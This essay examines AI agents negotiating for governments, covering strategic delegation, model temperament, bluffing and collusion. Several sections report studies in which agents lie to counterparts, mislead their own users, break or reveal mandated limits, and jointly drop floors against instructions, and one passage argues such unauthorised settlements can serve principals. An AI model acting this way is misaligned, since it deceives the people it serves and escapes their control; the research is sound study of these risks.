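Voters choose the leaders who negotiate for them abroad, so elections might show whether people pick tough representatives on purpose. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation*, a study of leaders' careers, finds that changes of leadership tend to bring in more hawkish leaders when an international crisis is likely. Strategic delegation would produce that pattern, but so would voters trusting a hawk to manage a fight or becoming angrier with the other country.

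The timing of the choice makes these explanations hard to separate. In Segendorff's model, a principal appoints its agent before the other side has done anything, in order to influence it. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that are trying to find out, over two periods, whether they can cooperate. Voters in one of them choose between a more hawkish and a more dovish party after seeing how the first period went, so they may prefer a hawk because the adversary has already let them down. Someone who saw only the election result couldn't tell whether the voters were making a commitment or reacting to what the adversary had done.

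Political scientists have paid more attention to whether hawks are better at making peace. The usual example is Richard Nixon, whose long record of anti-communism protected him from charges of weakness when he went to China in 1972. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran survey experiments and found that hawks have a domestic advantage over doves when they start a reconciliation with an enemy. Voters had more confidence in a reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a hawk than a dove as moderate for making the gesture. The advantage held whether the effort succeeded or failed.

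This reason for appointing a hawk has nothing to do with winning better terms. In the treaty example, A's parliament might ratify an even split that a known hawk negotiated but reject the same split from a known conciliator. An AI agent probably could not protect its government this way, since voters would probably judge the minister who wrote its mandate.

Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that conciliatory hawks may also face liabilities abroad that could offset their advantage at home. For conciliation to succeed, the other country has to respond in kind, and it has more reason to doubt a hawk's sincerity than a dove's. According to *To Agree or Not to Agree*, in *International Security*, a leader must be both able to deliver peace at home and willing to make it abroad, and hawks have the advantage on the first while doves have it on the second.

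A government may not need to send a hawkish agent. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dovish leader with a hawkish opposition has more bargaining power abroad, because the adversary would rather deal with the dove in future and so concedes more to keep the dove in office. A government with AI agents could try the same thing by sending a moderate agent and letting B know that a tougher one would replace it if the talks went badly. Software is easy to replace, so the government could easily carry out the threat. But it could also easily reverse the change, so B might wait for the moderate agent to come back.

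### Agents who can lose their jobs

A principal can also end up with an overly aggressive agent without wanting one. In *Bargaining on Behalf of Others and How to Fix It*, Hwang (2025) models talks in which each side can dismiss its agent after each deal or failed negotiation. Some agents mind the time and effort of bargaining more than others, and the principal can't see which kind it has. It wants an agent who doesn't mind, because such an agent can make a demanding first offer and risk a second round of talks.

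Suppose the agent has a private clue that the other side's negotiator is stubborn. An immediate generous offer would then be best for the principal. But an agent who just wants the talks to end would make the same offer, and a principal who cannot see the clue may dismiss anyone who makes it. So the agent demands too much, the other side refuses, and another round of bargaining leaves both sides worse off. The agent knows this is bad for the principal but does it to keep the job.

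The model also has equilibria in which the principal never dismisses anyone for being soft, and the agents then bargain according to their own costs. Hwang's examples of the bad case include American budget fights, such as the 35-day government shutdown that began in 2018 and cost about $3 billion in lost output. Hongbin Cai's 2000 model had a related result with an agent on only one side. The agent delays a deal to show that delay doesn't bother it.

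Hwang's remedies make delay worse for the negotiators. Representatives could bargain in uncomfortable isolation until they agree, or both sides could pay a tax for each day of a dispute. Isolation wouldn't put pressure on an AI agent, but a ministry could write a penalty for delay into the agent's mandate, so that it counts a month without a treaty as a loss.

Dismissing AI agents can have much the same effect even if they don't care about keeping their jobs. If a ministry rehearses with five models and drops those whose transcripts look soft, the remaining models will look tough, whether or not they get better terms. The ministry would do better to compare the deals the models reach, counting each failed negotiation at the value of the breakdown outcome. The official who writes the mandate can also lose a job. That official may set a higher floor than the minister would choose, because critics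 can say after an even split that a firmer agent would have got 6, whereas the official can blame the other country for a breakdown.

### Choosing a model means choosing a temperament

A government that doesn't specify how tough its AI agent should be still makes a choice when it picks a model. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten freely downloadable language models play five games against each other. One was Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. A player who dares gets the best result if the other swerves, but if both dare, both get the worst result. Every pairing played 300 separate single rounds.

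Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, dared in 96% of its rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters never dared. The 8B model scored 69.6 out of 100, the lowest of the ten models, though Llama 3.3 70B's score of 69.9 was within the margin of error. The 3B and 30B versions scored 87.5 and 87.3. A ministry that chose a model by its maker or size could easily have picked the wrong one.

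The payoffs in this version of Chicken discourage daring. On a scale where 0 is a collision and 100 is daring while the other player swerves, daring averages more than 87.5 only if opponents swerve more than seven times in eight. Players lose little by giving way in this game, so the result is weak evidence about talks in which giving way means a large loss.

The aggressive models came out ahead in another of the five games, a market game like the one Huck and colleagues used, in which each firm chooses how much to produce. The Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models held their output down. Two Llamas and a Qwen had the three highest scores, and Llama 3.3 70B, which did so badly in Chicken, came first. Many of its opponents were accommodating, unlike the students in Berlin.

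Mammadli and colleagues also tested automatic selectors that picked a model for each round, scoring them on results and running costs together. One selector was itself a language model, which was given a description of the game, the prices of the models and a record of earlier rounds. It did worst overall, with 61.0 in Chicken. A simple statistical method, which tries the models and increasingly favours those that have done well, scored 85.1 and was the best selector in every game, but it still scored lower than the best single model.

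That method learned over 300 rounds. In the contests between fixed models, additional data stopped revealing differences after about 150 repetitions. A government can't negotiate a treaty 150 times. It can rehearse, but then it learns which model does best against its guess about how the other side will negotiate.

### Why tests of hawkish models disagree

Two research projects have tested language models on foreign policy itself, and a ministry that read only one would get the wrong impression. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

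Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents turned a lesser but already extreme nuclear choice into all-out war. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting line, which made up about 7% of choices.

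Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. Claude did worse with deadlines, winning two games out of six after winning all six without them. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. But treaty talks usually have deadlines, and a ministry that tested a model without one might think it dovish and discover only at the end of the talks that it was not.

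The second project comes from the Centre for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 multiple-choice questions, made by varying the countries in 400 scenarios written by experts. On questions about the use of force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the most restrained, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B were the most escalatory. On questions about agreements, every model recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time for each of five major powers. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes this as a bias towards diplomacy. An updated version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds DeepSeek V3 to the more escalatory group.

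So Claude was among the doves in one project and a "calculating hawk", as Payne calls it, in the other. The versions differ, since the first CSIS tests used models from 2024, but the tasks differ more. In the benchmark, a model gives one piece of advice about a described situation, with no opponent and no consequences. In the simulation, it faces a rival for up to 40 turns and can lose territory, and eventually the game, by showing restraint. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so no deal could benefit both sides. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the scenarios were extreme, often with a regime facing annihilation, and that Payne didn't use the companies' top models.

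The options offered also affect what a model recommends. When the benchmark offered only force or no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force, but when it could also threaten force, it mostly chose the threat. One sample question concerns a trade agreement on cars that labour organisations oppose. The model can join or reject the agreement, but it can't ask for better terms, as a hawkish agent in delegation theory would. A model could therefore recommend joining every agreement in the benchmark and still refuse an even split in the treaty example.

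The models also tended to recommend more force to the United States and Britain than to Russia or China. Two governments that picked the same model might therefore get agents that differ in toughness, although the benchmark shows this difference only in advice on force, not in bargaining over terms.

A better test would let the model make counter-offers and record when it walked away. Publishing the results, however, might make tough models more attractive. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* recommends that the American and Chinese leaders discuss common benchmarks for crisis management. If a public benchmark measured how firmly each model holds out, and B knew which model A was using, B could tell that A had chosen a tough one, which strategic delegation requires.

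### An agent that matters without being used

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of some 80,000 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion among 13 language models to calculate which models principals ought to choose. Two principals each pick a model to play for them, and the payoffs come from games the models actually played. The calculation therefore already allows for agents that don't respond as theory says they should, which Huck's owners had to learn about from experience.

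A regulator sets the rules for Alice and Bob, such as the number of rounds and whether each side knows the other's circumstances. In one bargaining example with four available models, the regulator picks the rules that give the fairest result, and Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Then Alice releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules, she would use it, and the regulator's fairness score would drop from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to other rules, which score 0.99. Neither side uses the new model under those rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

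Alice gains from releasing a model that no one uses, because the regulator changes the rules to prevent its use. Shapira and colleagues compared more than 50,000 model releases. Among those that helped one side and hurt the other, up to about three in ten worked this way. Letting the regulator ban one model made this more common. In bargaining under a regulator who wants fairness, the share rose from 25% to 41%, because a new release could now change which model the regulator banned as well as which rules it chose.

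Two governments have no regulator above them, and if the rules of their talks are fixed, a model can't change the outcome in this way. But large conferences have a chair, and some disputes have a mediator, who may decide how many rounds to hold or what each delegation must disclose. If one government let it be known that it had a ruthless agent ready for long private talks, a mediator might switch to short public ones, which that government might prefer anyway. The calculation ranks models by their payoffs, not their toughness, so it doesn't establish that governments would choose hawkish ones.

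### Keeping the last word

All of this assumes that a government is willing to let an AI agent bargain for it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people choose how much of their bargaining to hand over to an AI. In groups of three, they traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of help, all based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own idea, and a delegate made the move itself, which the player could not stop. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn and act alone.

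When participants were asked which they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and 21% chose none. Yet groups did best when they had access to the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate added 8 percentage points, the coach 3 and the adviser less than 1. The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive, because the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help at once (p = 0.10).

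All three used the same model, so the difference came from what people did with its suggestions. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller. Most who consulted the coach kept their original offer. Players also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took about ten of those to answer. If players had had more time to think, the adviser might have done better.

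The delegate, which wasn't hawkish, helped by proposing bigger trades that suited both sides. Players in the delegate games who made all their own proposals earned slightly more than those who used it, though they may have been better traders. Still, a government might gain from an autonomous agent for reasons unrelated to toughness, and it would lose those gains too if it were reluctant to delegate.

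Participants who liked the adviser often said they wanted to stay in control. A minister has stronger reasons to want this than someone playing for a bonus of a few dollars. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a delegated agent makes a costly mistake, it is unclear whether to blame the person, the software or its developer, but parliament would blame the minister. Published accounts of AI in diplomacy fit this preference, since they describe systems that advise and draft but none that bargain autonomously. A government might still delegate negotiations if it lacked staff, or if its rivals' agents were working faster than its diplomats could reply.

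The decisions that people kept for themselves matter most for strategic delegation. In the delegate games, players let the AI make 49% of their proposals but only 26% of their decisions to accept or refuse an offer. A tough agent improves its principal's terms by refusing deals that the principal would have taken. If a government let its agent make offers but left the minister to decide whether to refuse them, the other state would be bargaining against the minister's reservation value, whatever the agent's floor. The same applies to a compromise that Zhu and colleagues suggest, in which the agent acts by itself unless its user overrules it within a set period. That might reassure a ministry, but the other state would have good reason to hold out until the minister stepped in.

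## False claims about what a government can accept

A government with a tough agent loses some treaties, because the agent refuses terms the government would have accepted. Falsely claiming to have a tough agent seems less risky. A's agent can tell B that it isn't allowed to accept less than 6, although its mandate lets it sign anything better than no treaty. A gets 6 if B believes the claim, and the agent can still settle for 5 if B doesn't.

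### Four ways to have one's hands tied

"We cannot go below 6" can describe four different situations, and B hears the same words in each.

The limit may be a *real constraint*, which exists whether or not the negotiator wants it. Putnam (1988) gives an example from the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s. American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule that tied the tariff on some imports to the price of similar American goods, but Congress would not ratify the change.

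A *chosen constraint* is one the government created itself, though it can bind just as firmly. In 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, promised to renegotiate the terms of Britain's membership of the European Union and then hold a referendum on whether to stay. Because voters could reject the new terms, other European leaders had a reason to offer more, though the promise also served a purpose within Cameron's own party. The terms were agreed in February 2016, but voters chose to leave that June. A tough mandate that a government gives its AI agent is also a chosen constraint.

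An *invented constraint* is a limit on what a government can accept that its negotiator claims exists but does not. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Joseph Stalin wanted territory and rights in the Far East in return for joining the war against Japan. He told Franklin Roosevelt that such terms would make the decision easier to explain to the Supreme Soviet, a parliament that approved whatever he put before it. A moderate agent that claims to have a tough mandate does much the same thing.

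In *preference hardening*, an agent takes something the principal really wants but would compromise on, and presents it as a fixed limit. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan's delegates insisted that their country's security required a battle fleet 70% the size of America's. Their government did want 70%, but it had cabled them that they could accept 60% if necessary. American codebreakers read the cable, and the United States held out until Japan accepted 60%, together with a freeze on new fortifications in much of the Pacific.

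### When a treaty needs approval at home

Putnam describes diplomacy as a *two-level game*. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then people at home accept or reject it. This ratification may be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate, or it may be informal, as when labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. Both countries must ratify the same text, so people at home can't amend it without reopening the talks.

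Putnam defines a country's *win-set* as the set of agreements that would pass at home. Two countries can reach a treaty only if their win-sets overlap, which is less likely when the win-sets are smaller. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements over the islands, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons.

But a small win-set can also improve the terms. If B knows that A's parliament will reject any share below 6, B must choose between 4 and nothing, so A gets 6 instead of 5. The parliament plays the same role as the board of directors in Schelling's house sale. This limit is more believable than most because a minister who could lower their own minimum at the last minute can't change what a parliamentary majority will accept.

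A's government therefore has a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, which it knows more about than B does. When A's agent says that parliament will reject 5, B faces the same choice as it did with the minister's public floor, so it should give way if it thinks the claim has more than a one in five chance of being true. A government whose claims were true only a third of the time would still get 6 every time. If governments made the claim so often that fewer than one in five were true, B would hold at 5, and a government whose parliament really would reject 5 would lose its treaty.

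The need to make believable promises also limits exaggeration. Putnam distinguishes between a government that chooses to break its word and one that can't keep it because ratification fails, and notes that a negotiator might present the first case as the second. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the Americans had to convince their partners that domestic politics severely limited what President Carter could promise on energy, but that he could deliver whatever he did promise. A negotiator who exaggerates a government's weakness at home makes its promises less believable. In 1985–87, German officials feared that the Reagan administration could not carry out any commitment to cut its budget deficit, which Putnam considers a key obstacle to economic coordination.

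### What private information costs

Exaggeration can prevent deals even when both sides bargain for themselves. Economists' standard example is a sale, which fits the treaty if B sells emission cuts to A. The cuts cost the seller *s* and are worth *b* to the buyer. Each side knows only its own number, and each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile whenever *b* is greater than *s*, which happens half the time.

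Suppose a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. The seller does better by asking for a little more than its true cost, because it gets a higher price in every trade that still happens and loses only trades that were barely worth making. The buyer has the same reason to offer a little less than its true value.

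Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, discuss an equilibrium of this game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found:

seller's price = ⅔*s* + ¼

buyer's price = ⅔*b* + 1/12

If the cuts cost the seller 0.4 and are worth 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they don't trade, although a deal would have produced a combined gain of 0.2. If the cuts are worth 0.8 to the buyer, it offers 0.62 and they trade at 0.57. Setting the two prices equal shows that they trade only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least ¼. The chance of that is (¾)²/2 = 9/32, or about 28%. Seven of every 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the total gains.

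No other way of bargaining would do better on average in this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite considered every set of rules under which each side can refuse to take part if it expects to end up worse off. Under any such rules, a neutral coordinator could ask both sides for their numbers in confidence and then bargain for each side as it would have bargained for itself. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to study only procedures in which each side does best by reporting honestly.

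They proved that no such procedure can make trade happen exactly when it is worthwhile unless an outsider subsidises it. The result holds for any two overlapping ranges of values, provided that every value in each range is possible and the two values are independent. A procedure could make both sides honest by having the buyer pay the seller's stated cost and the seller receive the buyer's stated value. The buyer would then have no reason to understate its value, and the seller would have no reason to overstate its cost, but somebody would have to cover the difference between the two payments. In the example, that subsidy would average 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as the two sides would gain from trading.

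Some bargaining problems fall outside the theorem. If both governments know that B's cost is below 0.5 and A's value is above 0.5, they can agree on a price of 0.5 without revealing anything else. The theorem also assumes that the value of an extra euro to each side doesn't depend on how much money that side already has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that fully efficient trade is possible if the traders' preferences don't depend too strongly on what each of them privately knows. But governments often don't know whether any treaty would suit both of them. Faster or cleverer AI agents would not remove the loss in those cases, as long as neither government could prove its own cost or value.

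### AI agents that overstate limits

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues measured how often AI agents harden their users' preferences. The study covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, such as selling a bicycle or dividing camping supplies. In half the negotiations, both agents had only written instructions. In the other half, one agent could also consult its user, played by another language model, and needed that user's consent to a deal.

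With a user present, payouts rose by 13.7% on average. Agents generally made smaller concessions, and their average number of offers rose from 2.9 to 5.0. Preference hardening rose from 2.92% of negotiations to 17.35%. In one case, a user gave the agent a target figure, explained that lower offers could still be acceptable, and warned it not to make up a tougher limit. The agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

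Part of the increase may occur because a user who discusses targets with an agent gives it more wishes that it can falsely present as firm limits. Hardening wishes in this way was barely related to payout, with a typical correlation of 0.08. The weak correlation doesn't prove that the tactic fails, because agents may use it most when talks are already going badly.

Pan and colleagues treat hardening as a possibly legitimate tactic and count it separately from misaligned behaviour. Misaligned behaviour toward the other side rose from 2.6% of negotiations to 5.5% and was not correlated with payout. Most of it was misstatements about the talks themselves. One agent claimed the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the increase was $200. The other side could check such a claim against its own messages, so these misstatements look more like mistakes than bluffs. False urgency, such as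 a threat to turn to buyers who did not exist, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%.

The better payouts depended on what the user said. When the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", payouts did not rise, but agents still misbehaved toward the other side in 3.7% of negotiations.

Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of the negotiations where they had one. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent pressed its user to accept a deal by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to lower the price. In a test with four of the models, removing the user's final approval cut the rate from 13.4% to 4.3%, probably because agents do much of their reporting at that step. If a minister keeps final approval, the ministry's own agent could therefore invent a constraint and attribute it to the other country.

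Instructions to bargain hard can also produce deception that nobody asked for. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models played a four-player game of conquest with private talks and non-binding deals. One added instruction told agents to propose deals that favoured them, even if the others might refuse. It didn't mention deception, but the agents deceived someone in 30.3% of negotiations, up from 21.1%. They also kept fewer of their agreements (63.9%, down from 70.6%) and won more of their games (30.9%, up from 22.2%).

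The extra lies probably contributed little to the extra wins. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive whenever necessary, deception rose to 83% and the agents won 32.7% of their games. Agents told to ask their opponents for military support won almost as often, 30.9%, with hardly more deception than usual, so asking for more seems to have been enough to win more games. However, the game has only one winner, and the lies were mostly about promises and intentions, not about the least a player would accept.

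Facing a tough agent can make people more willing to let their own agent lie. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch asked people which tactics they would authorise an AI agent to use, before and after a ten-minute negotiation against a computer. Some faced a tough agent, which opened by demanding nearly everything, and others a fair one, but none of the agents lied. Willingness to authorise misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 on a seven-point scale among people who faced a tough agent, and hardly changed among those who faced a fair one. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no significant difference. A government that sends an honest but tough agent may therefore meet a less honest one next time, although a ministry would presumably be harder to provoke than someone negotiating online for a few minutes.

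### AI agents that give the limit away

A bluff fails if the agent reveals what its principal would accept. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had small OpenAI models bargain over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Seller agents often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at the seller's minimum. The models could also bluff. One, o4-mini, invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

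Newer models have the same problem when they receive a mandate like a government's. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports results for 17 freely downloadable models on SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Each agent could accept offers above one threshold by itself, could never go below a lower limit, and had to ask its principal about anything in between. Depending on the model, agents broke the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations and revealed it to the other side in 2% to 80%. All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it.

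A threatening tone did not prevent this. In a dispute over an internet bill, one agent warned that its client would file a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145. The company paid exactly $145. When the principal tightened the limit during the talks, as a ministry might, 13% of the agreements that agents reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

Once the simulated counterpart in Liu's test learns an agent's limit, it offers exactly that. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the surplus available to it, but adding one sentence that stated its limit reduced this to zero. Language models often exploit a known limit less fully. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries. When only one side knew both limits, that side did worse. Claude Opus 4.7 sellers who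 knew the buyer's limit got 28% of the surplus.

Those informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits. On a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpfulness against one's own interest), they averaged a little over 1, and their claims brought them no advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in car sales. Sellers who received a list of the buyer's priorities identified them correctly but then mostly accommodated them, which benefited the buyers at the sellers' expense.

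A government shouldn't count on its opponent's agent being this inept. In the MIT competition, the agent that tricked its counterparts into listing their best offers used the answers to claim a great deal of value. Training can also remove the weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, and it got better deals but became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded lying. One version trained as a seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid. When the researchers trained a model to play both roles and had it bargain with itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the surplus. A ministry that trained its agent only to win good terms might unintentionally make it dishonest.

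### Would an honest model be a handicap?

The experiments can't settle whether an agent that refuses to lie would lose to one willing to lie, as an official might worry. The five models in the grocery study differed in honesty and earned almost the same, but each bargained against a copy of itself. Two copies that nearly always reach a deal will average about half the surplus each, however honest they are.

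The usual reply is that a reputation for honesty makes true limits believable. Suppose A and B negotiate often, and in one negotiation out of ten A's parliament will reject anything below 6. When A's agent claims no limit, they split the surplus evenly, 5 each. If the agent claims a limit only when A has one, B can believe it, and A averages 5.1. If the agent claims a limit every time, B never offers more than 5, and A averages only 4.5 because its parliament rejects one treaty in ten. The reputation is worth the difference, 0.6 per negotiation. A lie that B believes gets A 6 instead of 5, so lying benefits A only if A expects at most one more negotiation with B, or expects B not to find out.

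The reply fails if real limits are common. If A's parliament insists on 6 in three negotiations out of ten, B does better by giving way than by risking the treaty, even if A's agent claims that limit every time. A then always gets 6, whereas an honest agent would average 5.3. Lies about limits are also hard to catch, because B sees A's parliament ratify a treaty that gives A 6 but never learns whether it would have ratified one that gave A 5.

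An honest agent could avoid lying by refusing to discuss limits at all, but it would have to stay silent even when it had a real limit that it wanted B to believe. If it spoke up only then, B would infer from its silence in other negotiations that it had no limit.

It is also unclear whose reputation is at stake. Putnam considered it an open question how far a country's reputation carries over to its negotiators, and how far theirs carries over to the country. If many governments used the same AI model, its conduct for one government might affect whether others believed it when it negotiated for another. B could then learn about the model from far more negotiations than it will ever have with A, though A's instructions could still make the model behave differently for A than for other governments.

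Dealing repeatedly with the same partner may encourage honesty. In the conquest game, agents told to keep returning to one partner deceived in 7.4% of negotiations, compared with 21.1% without that instruction. They also won less often, though that could be chance. Concern for reputation may not explain the drop in deception, because the agents were also told to treat the partner as an ally.

A government with an honest model could get much of the effect of a bluff by writing a floor of 6 into the mandate, so that the agent could truthfully say it may not accept less. But if B refused, the agent couldn't retreat to 5, as a bluffing agent could, unless the ministry rewrote the mandate. If every government's agent refused to lie, there might be fewer bluffs but more tough agents and more failed talks. And if the ministry had always intended to lower the floor once B refused, the agent's true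 statement about its mandate would mislead B about what the government would accept.

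## Agents that settle with each other against their principals' interests

A floor of 6 in A's mandate works only if A's agent keeps to it. The agent could truthfully tell B that it isn't allowed to accept less than 6 and then accept 5. It might have misread its instructions or been outnegotiated. It might also have colluded with B's agent, and a ministry that read the transcript would probably mistake the deal for an ordinary compromise.

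### What counts as collusion

*Collusion* here means that two agents jointly depart from their mandates at a principal's expense. Suppose that under their mandates, A's agent must insist on inspections of B's power stations and B's agent must insist on payment in advance, and each ministry considers its own demand essential. The two demands hold up the talks, so the agents drop both and sign, each giving way only because the other does. A then can't check that B has made the cuts, and B can't be sure that A will pay.

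The same exchange would be ordinary cooperation if both governments had authorized their agents to trade these clauses away. Governments usually want agents that can find such trades.

Two copies of one model may also behave alike without coordinating. If the model tends to give up awkward clauses near a deadline, both agents will do so, as each would against a human diplomat. A ministry can check for this by rehearsing its agent against a counterpart that always keeps to its own mandate. If the agent still gives up the clause, the problem is the agent's own tendency rather than coordination.

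A deal can also harm a third state. If A and B agree to move their dirtiest power stations to the border with C, both get what they wanted, so their agents have not acted against their interests. Still, C's government might well call the deal collusion, as economists do when firms keep prices high at their customers' expense.

An agent can also fail its principal without agreeing to anything. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which left the shoppers worse off.

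### Two agents that drop their floors

Suppose governments A and B each forbid their agents to accept less than 6 of the surplus of 10, and neither has a fallback. Obedient agents would deadlock, and both governments would get nothing. If the agents instead ignore their minimums and agree to an even split, they have jointly disobeyed their instructions, but it is less clear that either government is worse off.

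This arguably serves both governments well, because each gets 5 instead of 0. If the ministers had learned of the deadlock the night before the deadline, both would have told their agents to lower their secret floors to 5. By settling on their own, the agents avoided the risk that nobody would call in time.

A ministry could reply that its agent didn't know why the floor had been set. A's parliament might reject 5, and the treaty would then fail after the deadline for a better one had passed. A might have a fallback worth 5.5 that it didn't tell the agent about, since language models often reveal such things to the other side. Or A might want this floor to hold so that other countries will believe the next one. An agent that overrides its floor whenever a deal looks worthwhile is making a decision that the government meant to make itself.

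If A has no such hidden reason, the even split leaves neither government worse off than obedience would, so by the definition above it is unauthorised but not collusion. A still loses something if other countries come to expect its agent to accept even splits. A counterpart with no floor of its own would give 6 to an agent that would otherwise walk away, but it has no reason to give more than 5 to one that will accept 5.

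Governments that expected such settlements would all give their agents high floors. If agents dropped their floors only when the floors clashed, a high floor would win 6 from a counterpart without one and lose nothing against a counterpart with one. In the selection game, *p* would rise to 1. Both governments would appoint tough agents, no talks would fail, and each would get 5. The arrangement would hurt governments whose parliaments really would reject 5, because their floors would look like everyone else's.

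If agents split the surplus evenly regardless of their floors, a hawkish mandate would have no effect. A government that wanted more than half could let a minister, rather than the agent, decide whether to accept a deal. It could also mislead its own agent, for instance by falsely telling it that parliament would reject 5.

Or it could look for a more obedient model. Suppose each ministry can choose either a model that always keeps to a floor of 6 or a flexible one that drops it in a clash. An obedient agent gets 6 from a flexible one and leaves it 4. Two flexible agents get 5 each, and two obedient agents get nothing. A therefore wants an obedient agent if B's is flexible, and a flexible one if B's is obedient. If neither can see the other's choice, in one equilibrium each chooses the obedient model one time in five. Then 4% of talks fail and each government averages 4.8, slightly less than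 if both had chosen flexible agents.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a more general account of what can go wrong when several principals each send an agent. A *control* failure occurs between a principal and its own agent, and a *cooperation* failure occurs between the agents. Either can be a problem of alignment, where the parties want different things, or of capability, where their goals agree but they can't achieve them.

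In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars' objectives depend on speed and comfort, and both cars lose time if they take the same road. The passengers have their own preferences.

| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | The cars' scores | The passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
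| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. The passengers would gain most from better control of the cars. If car 1 shared its passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. They would also gain if the cars cooperated better, keeping their own objectives but taking turns on the autobahn. Each car would then average 4 instead of 3, and the passengers would average 3.5 and 4.5.

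Sourbut and colleagues turn these ideas into four measures that run from 0 to 1. An agent's individual alignment is 1 if its preferences match its principal's and 0 if they are the exact opposite. Its individual capability is how close it comes to the best response to what the others do. Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are. Collective capability measures how much of the loss from self-interested play the agents avoid.

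Each measure can be high while the others are low. Even with perfect control, the principals can lose almost everything they could have gained together, as in a prisoners' dilemma. If control and the agents' capabilities are all perfect, no other outcome would be better for every principal. But the total may still fall short of the maximum, because the agents may give the principals' interests different weights from those implied by the principals' own payoffs.

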